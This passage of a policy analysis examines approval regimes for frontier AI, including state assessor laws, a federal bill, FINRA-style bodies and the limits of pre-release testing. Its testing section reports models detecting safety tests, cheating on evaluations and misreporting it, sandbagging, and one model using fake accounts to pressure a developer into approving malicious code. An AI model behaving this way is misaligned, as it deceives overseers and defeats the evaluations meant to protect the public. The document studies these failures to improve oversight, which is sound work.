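The article also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. Most of those years are spent on research and trials, though, and the FDA's goal for clearing an AI device is 90 days. That is still between a fifth and a third of a model's useful life, so the objection is still relevant. Giving hospitals or cyber defenders early access would reduce the harm from waiting.

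The FDA can speed up approval by accepting early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and asking for further studies later. According to Carpenter, more than seven in ten of the follow-up commitments and reports for new drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. An AI regulator that approved models early would therefore need a credible threat to withdraw them.

Out of Control also warns that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. The record for medical devices is more encouraging. Small businesses submitted 51% of clearance applications in the 2025 financial year, according to the FDA, and AuntMinnie reports that 502 of the 740 companies with an authorised AI device have only one. But clearance is the lighter route, and the fees for full approval are 22 times as high, not counting the cost of trials.

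#### Whether approval invites retaliation

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) predicts that an approval agency for AI would punish companies that are out of political favour and fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that even the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. Political interference is a greater danger with AI because models produce speech. *Out of Control* argues that requiring permission for them may violate the First Amendment, a question the courts would have to settle.

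Londoño nevertheless considers the present informal system worse in some respects. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, it relied on verbal evidence, and the public learned of the alleged security flaw from the press. OpenAI delayed a model after a reported request from the White House. A process set by Congress would need technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal. Londoño still opposes FDA-style approval and wants Congress to write a law limited to significant risks.

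His comparison answers much of the objection, because officials can retaliate even without an approval system. But a statute would also let them delay a model by not deciding, so it would need a firm deadline. The drug study suggests what harm that deadline might do if the regulator is understaffed, so Congress would also have to fund enough reviewers to meet it.

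## Licensed private assessors and industry-funded bodies in the United States

No US agency does for general-purpose models what the FDA does for medical devices. In 2026 several states turned to private assessors to fill part of the gap, and members of Congress proposed doing the same nationally. Google and some officials prefer a body that the industry would fund and help run under government supervision.

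An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private assessor that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, quotes a summary by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. In her account, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether companies achieve them, and companies take part because verification benefits them. For example, a state might set a limit on how often a companion chatbot may encourage self-harm and leave each IVO to work out how to test for it. Supporters argue that competing assessors can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law.

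Like EU notified bodies, IVOs are usually private and hired by the company they assess. But a notified body works from requirements that apply to everyone, while an IVO proposes its own tests, which the government approves when it grants the licence. This avoids the wait for common standards that helped to delay the EU's rules, but two IVOs may hold similar products to different standards.

### Three state laws

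California, Illinois and Connecticut each passed a law on private assessment in 2026, but none of these laws requires a company to get an assessor's approval before release.

| Law | Who must be assessed | When | Who pays | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | No set time | The assessed company may pay | No consequence under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | The developer | Publication of a redacted report, and a possible fine if the developer broke the law |
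| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | No set time, but again after a major change to the model | Not specified | The developer gets no verification, or loses it |

#### California

California will designate assessors, but no one will be required to use them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO) and the procedures for losing that status. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. Companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report what its assessments found.

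An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption during drafting (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This better protects victims when an assessor has been careless, but gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

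#### Illinois

Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory without licensing the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It was the first US law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the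 premises without copying or taking notes.

The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides how much risk is too much. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can break into a well-defended network with no human help. If a new model needs a few hints from a person, the developer can release it without those safeguards and still pass the audit.

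The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but nobody can block a model's release because of a bad audit. If the developer has broken the law, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

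Illinois requires some disclosure before or at release. The developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessment for each new model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. From January 2027, it must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

#### Connecticut

Connecticut's law comes closest to Hadfield's model. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot with at most five IVOs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant must name the harms it will check for, propose an acceptable level of risk for each, and explain how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. The assessor drafts the safety outcome and the state approves it, which gives government a smaller role than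 Hadfield describes.

A developer that passes can cite the result as evidence if a private party sues it over a harm the IVO checked for, but not if the state brings an enforcement action. It loses this benefit if it misled the IVO, acted recklessly or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

The state can also remove an IVO, for example if a verified model caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this exposed a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts, when there may be few verified models and little evidence about harm.

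Other states are more tentative. Virginia has asked a commission to study IVOs, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

### The FRONTIER AI Act

A bill in Congress would combine licensed assessors with compulsory assessment. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over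 the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two main tiers of duties. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework, if followed, is adequate. Illinois has no equivalent of this second check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* counts the distinction between compliance and adequacy among the bill's strengths.

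The bill considers a developer's precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The principle is clear but very hard to apply. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1% and fails if the chance is 3%. No assessor can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

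The IVO would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any limits on what it could examine. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw the report. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

The bill doesn't require the IVO's approval before a release. If an IVO reported in January and the developer launched a new model in March, the next regular report might not arrive until July. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and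 a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

This is much closer to a proper procedure than the order that took Fable 5 offline in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might still use export controls by giving a different reason, so the bill would limit improvised orders but not rule them out.

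The bill relies on the office of a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the IVOs and write three sets of rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill does to set up that office. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets. If the federal office were slow to license its first IVO, states could not fill the gap with stricter rules.

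### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to place independent evaluators inside their companies. The evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

An evaluator working inside the company can see things that a tester with a few weeks of remote access would miss, such as a model still in training or a disagreement among staff over a safety result. But evaluators can work there only with the company's consent. No licensing body has approved them, and they have no legal power to delay a release.

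Kalkar and colleagues report that tension over what the evaluators may publish already threatens their independence. They also question how much information and time the evaluators will get. Some secrecy is reasonable, but if the company decides what to leave out, readers can't tell whether a cut protects the public or the company's reputation.

Illinois partly addresses this by making developers describe and justify their redactions. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by giving the full report to the company and to the public body that designates IVOs, and by publishing a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. Other IVOs would review disputed technical findings. An evaluator could also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, which would stop a company from improving its result by withholding information. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt such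 terms without waiting for a law.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers fund it and hold some of the seats on its board, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. The United States also uses self-regulatory organisations like this one for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

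Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. His later article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), describes how quickly others took up the idea. Google published its own plan in June and called the body a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan.

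Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The early proposals left many other details open, including how the body would handle disputes from developers over results. Thomas tries to fill in these details.

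#### Membership and board

Thomas would require any company that maintains a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations to become a member. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The government supervisor would set the membership threshold, because established companies could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry members together, so that no company had its own seat. A new independent member would need a majority of both the industry members and the existing independent members, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Hassabis would recruit eminent scientists, but Thomas thinks judgement and experience of adversarial oversight matter more than academic distinction.

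#### Funding and supervision

A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy. Thomas argues that this would dilute any one developer's influence and pay for engineers who cost about $1 million a year, far more than civil service salaries. The dilution would be incomplete because Google both rents out computing power and builds frontier models.

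Bessent's plan would have the SEC supervise, because it has decades of experience with such bodies. Thomas prefers a new agency in the Commerce Department built around CAISI, the federal testing centre, because the SEC lacks the expertise to judge cyber and biological tests. Either supervisor could face political pressure, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the board for independence. Its members would serve terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

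The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without this threat the industry would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop.

#### Enforcement

In Thomas's design, a model would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use it, even inside the company that made it. Examiners would also audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. A developer that disagreed with a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle major fines and the suspension of released models.

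With compulsory tests and the power to refuse, this would be approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, although a private body would make the first decision. It would be considerably stricter than "self-regulation" suggests. Rivals have a commercial reason to want the rules enforced against each other, but they also share an interest in keeping compliance cheap, which the independent majority would have to resist.

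### Government examiners and the aviation model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a regulator like the one for aviation, with power to block a release. In the United States, a manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe and can't put it into service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the government would instead have to show that a model was dangerous. If the evidence was inconclusive, an aviation-style regulator would keep the model off the market, while the act would let people use it.

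A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would give the government something closer to an emergency power than to aircraft certification. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster, such as one that killed at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the government more of the work. Officials would set minimum safety standards and examine every covered developer themselves from the start. The group sees no healthy market of IVOs yet, so private assessors would come in gradually:

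1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The developer adds one accredited IVO of its choice for each type of risk.
3. The government assigns a second IVO in place of most of its own examinations.

The government would still carry out some examinations in every field so that its staff could check the IVOs' work. It would also always decide for itself whether a developer's framework is good enough, a decision the FRONTIER AI Act would give to an IVO. ARI has the better argument, because how much risk the public should bear is a political decision, and voters can't remove a private assessor.

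In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The developer would also have to specify in its framework, in advance, when it must stop. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI suggests halting the work until they settled the matter. That rule is closer to aviation regulation than anything in the FRONTIER AI Act, though a cautious examiner could use it to delay a release for a long time.

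### Industry control

The most common objection to private assessment is that the industry will control it. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose writers include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The article also notes a concern that public members of a FINRA-style board can come to serve other interests over time. It proposes funding the safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting AI companies fund only shared testing tools.

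An IVO that a developer hires is more exposed to pressure from that developer than a FINRA-style body is, because the developer can hire another IVO instead. Supporters of IVOs answer that the market can reward good work. In a second Fathom press release, chief executive Andrew Freedman calls for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER AI Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

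Whether this discipline works depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. Connecticut could learn within a year or two that a verified chatbot was leaking personal data. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax assessor of frontier models could keep its licence and its clients for many years before anything exposed its poor work. To catch this sooner, officials would need to repeat some of the assessor's tests themselves, as ARI proposes.

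Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The weak point is that the fees are voluntary, because a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out. Congress could solve this by making the clearinghouse the only source of auditors for a compulsory assessment. (Experiments on who should pay auditors also bear on this choice.)

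### Constitutionality

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint senior officials who carry out federal law. Congress can let the president alone, courts or department heads appoint less senior ones. FINRA's staff examine brokers and enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in either of these ways.

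Thomas responds to a related objection, that Congress may not hand government power to private bodies. He argues that the government would supervise the body by approving every rule, hearing appeals and keeping the power to enforce the rules itself. This doesn't fully answer Morgan, who objects to the kind of independence Thomas wants, with board members whom the president can't remove. Giving the president more control would reduce the legal risk but leave the body more exposed to political pressure. IVOs probably face less legal risk on this ground, as long as they only report their findings and officials make every binding decision.

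### Concentration on catastrophic risk

Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition excludes a hiring tool that rejects thousands of older applicants. It also excludes a chatbot that worsens the mental illness of many users in separate conversations, even if the total harm is greater than that of one large accident.

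Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus will produce assessors who can answer developers' questions but not those of a hospital or employer using the product. They want IVOs to examine a particular version of a system in a particular use, without counting a good result for one use towards another. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that the public won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

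Starting with catastrophes makes sense, though, because developers would be least able to pay for those harms afterwards. The FRONTIER AI Act would also leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI and to protect minors. Connecticut's pilot already covers ordinary injuries, property damage and harm to privacy.

The strength of that reply depends on whether anyone uses the voluntary schemes. The compulsory audits cover a few frontier developers, while the maker of a hiring tool can ignore both California's IVOs and Connecticut's. States could require an assessment for a short list of uses such as hiring, as the EU does, but the EU lets most makers of listed systems assess themselves.

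## What tests before release can and cannot show

Public institutes and private assessors both rely largely on giving a model tasks and recording what it does. Such tests can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but they provide much weaker evidence that it cannot or would not.

### Proving that a model cannot or will not

A single success proves that a model has a capability, provided it really did the task. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Britain's Zero Energy network, it showed that it could carry out such an attack. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

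A test may also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 5% of attempts. An assessor who runs the test 12 times has a 54% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. At $50 each, roughly what the quickest Zero Energy run cost, those 50 attempts would cost $2,500.

Testers show that a model cannot do something by drawing out its best performance on the task and seeing it fail. But to show that a model will not do something it is able to do, they would have to observe it in every kind of situation where it might, and nobody can list all of those.

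Some researchers therefore prefer to argue that a model is unable to cause severe harm. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, designed five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people who oversee it. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

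The argument that a model is safe because it fails tests of dangerous capabilities holds only until a model passes them. Tests also become less informative as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that models now score so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research that the tests can't measure further progress.

### What a clean test result means

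Suppose testers run a model n times independently and never see a certain failure. If the failure's true rate is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

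The table compares this limit with ten million uses a day, which is a modest figure for a chatbot like ChatGPT.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The real number of failures may be zero, but the tests can't show that. A limit of 10,000 failures a day may be good enough when the failure is a rude answer, but even one a day is too many when it is advice that would help someone make a nerve agent.

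These figures also assume that the testers notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

The upper limit on the failure rate is valid only if the test runs are independent, and often they are not. If 3,000 test questions are 100 situations, each worded 30 ways, and the wording makes no difference, the testers have only 100 independent results. This raises the upper limit from 0.1% to 3%. Failures in real use also come in clusters, because someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can share it with thousands of others.

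The tests also don't represent real use. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the limited settings that testers prepare with the unlimited range of situations after release, including deliberate attacks. Attackers search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Such a prompt might be one in a billion, so random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

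OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In June 2026, according to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*, it published a method for predicting a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to be useful. But the method could not estimate the rate of behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day.

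### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. There is growing evidence that some don't. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models could tell tests from real use reasonably well. Many safety policies require safeguards only if a model shows dangerous capabilities in tests, so a model that did worse whenever it recognised a test could reach the public without safeguards it needed.

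In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that several Chinese frontier models recognised safety tests and changed their answers, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for test awareness. That doesn't necessarily mean it behaved differently in 60% of tests, because a model can recognise a test without changing its answers.

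During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether the newer models had better training or were more aware of the test. Customers will benefit from the improvement if it came from training, but it may disappear outside the test if it came from awareness. An assessor can't tell from the test scores alone which explanation is right.

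Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may do things it would not do in real use.

Giving assessors more access only partly solves the problem that a model may recognise tests and behave differently during them. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not resolve this. The EU's power to make a developer turn off its logging does not resolve it either, since the model may recognise the tests on its own. Records of real use would help more, because an assessor could check whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

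### Cheating in tests

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer.

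Britain's safety institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate at 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An assessor couldn't take a success in those runs at face value. The true rates may be higher, since the institute's automated monitor probably missed some attempts.

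More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods strongly influence how often its models cheat, so developers can probably reduce the rate. But a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are harder to notice and do more damage.

The institute also tried two simple ways of detecting cheating, and neither was enough. When asked what they had done, the models didn't reliably report cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

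The institute's staff therefore read the transcripts themselves before publishing any capability result. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. But this review takes time, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not give them much.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help. It could not complete the measurement, and gave cheating as the reason. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the American testing centre, also examines the problem.

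An assessor who catches a model cheating on a test can't trust its score, but has learned that the model may also break a customer's rules.

### Safety cases and METR's reviews

Since no single test can establish that a model is safe, some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assesses the risk that Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk "very low, but not fully negligible."

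Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a similar argument at greater length. One part concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has four main steps:

- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
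- If a model is misaligned anyway, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

An argument like this is useful because assessors can see its assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned and that monitoring would miss 10% of misaligned models. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that both happen is 0.5%. But a model that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. In the worst case, monitoring misses every misaligned model and the risk is 5%. An assessor can concentrate on whether the two failures are related instead of judging 186 pages as a whole.

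Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

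METR's reason for agreeing affects whether its verdict extends to later models. Good safeguards may also keep the next model safe, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next one needs a new argument. METR's verdict therefore applies to the models Anthropic had in July 2026 and gives little assurance about their successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not run their own tests.

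Even with much more access, METR could not settle a related question, about models that speed up AI research, because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw extensive private data. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

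Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. She wants outsiders to investigate the main questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

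Her criticism applies much less to safety cases for narrow products. The maker of a mammogram program can say how many cancers the program finds, and a regulator can check that figure. A safety case for loss of control can show which evidence is missing but can't supply it.

### What a single check at release misses

A check at release comes too late to cover the developer's own use of a model before then. In its August report, Anthropic considers misalignment more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. METR tried to assess internal use directly in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily.

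The product also changes after release, and adding a tool can matter as much as changing the model. A chatbot that could only suggest a foolish bank transfer can make one once it is connected to the user's bank account. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that assessors list with each finding the version, the connected tools, the users and anything left out of the assessment. Readers could then see whether a result still applied to the current product.

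The same product's results can mean different things in different settings. Suppose the mammogram program finds 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If it screens 10,000 women, of whom 50 have cancer, it raises 45 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are right. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cancer, it raises 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so half are right. A doctor who trusted every alarm would do far more harm in the first setting, although the program is equally accurate in both.

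Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, according to AISI. This finding describes the model as they tested it, but anyone with a copy can train it further or connect it to better tools years later.

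### Staged release, reassessment and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 5,000 early users each use it 20 times a day for 30 days, and a certain failure never appears in those three million uses. The upper limit on its rate is then about one in a million, which would still allow about ten failures a day at ten million daily uses. This is stronger evidence than most test programmes could provide, and it comes from real work. Delaying wider access also gives defenders time to repair their systems, as Anthropic intended when it gave Mythos Preview to 50 organisations.

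Developers choose early users they trust, so a month without incidents among them is little evidence of how criminals would use the model. A month is also too short to detect harms that develop slowly, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. Developers of open-weight models can run them on their own servers before publishing the weights. This gives them better evidence for deciding whether to publish, but publication still cannot be undone.

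Repeating the assessment after every material change covers updates and new tools, but someone has to decide which changes are material. A reasonable compromise between fully reassessing every update and trusting the developer's judgement is to run a short set of tests on every version, with a full assessment when the results shift or the product gains a new capability, such as making payments. The FDA's update plans for medical devices work on a similar principle. The short tests can still miss changes in behaviour that they don't measure, and reassessment at release doesn't address earlier use inside the company.

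Post-market monitoring, the collection of safety evidence after a product has gone on sale, can reveal rare failures and unexpected uses, and it records behaviour outside staged tests. Assessors already rely on such evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents, which an assessor working before release would not have had.

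Monitoring finds most problems only after they have occurred, so it suits small, frequent and reversible harms much better than catastrophes. It also depends on someone noticing the problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers (programs that screen what people ask and what a model answers), which the company disclosed after overlooking it for eleven months. During those months, the absence of alarms was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Because of the gap, the company revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

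A developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before launching a hosted service. This evidence must include tests of the model with its safeguards removed and tests after evaluators have tried to make it dangerous through further training.

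## The staff, money, access and time an assessor needs

Retraining a model to find out how dangerous it could become takes specialists, computing power, close access to the model and usually several weeks. Public assessors differ widely in how much of each they have.

### Staff and budgets

| Body | Staff and funding | Legal right to examine an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026); £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
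| US: CAISSI | Headcount not public; $10 million from Congress for 2026, about $15 million with a loan | None |
| EU: AI Office | More than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists (2025) | Yes, enforceable since August 2026, though developers may dispute it for models still in testing |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff (late 2025) | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch (November 2024) | None of its own, but a ministry can investigate suspected violations |
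| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it (from 2022) | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | None |
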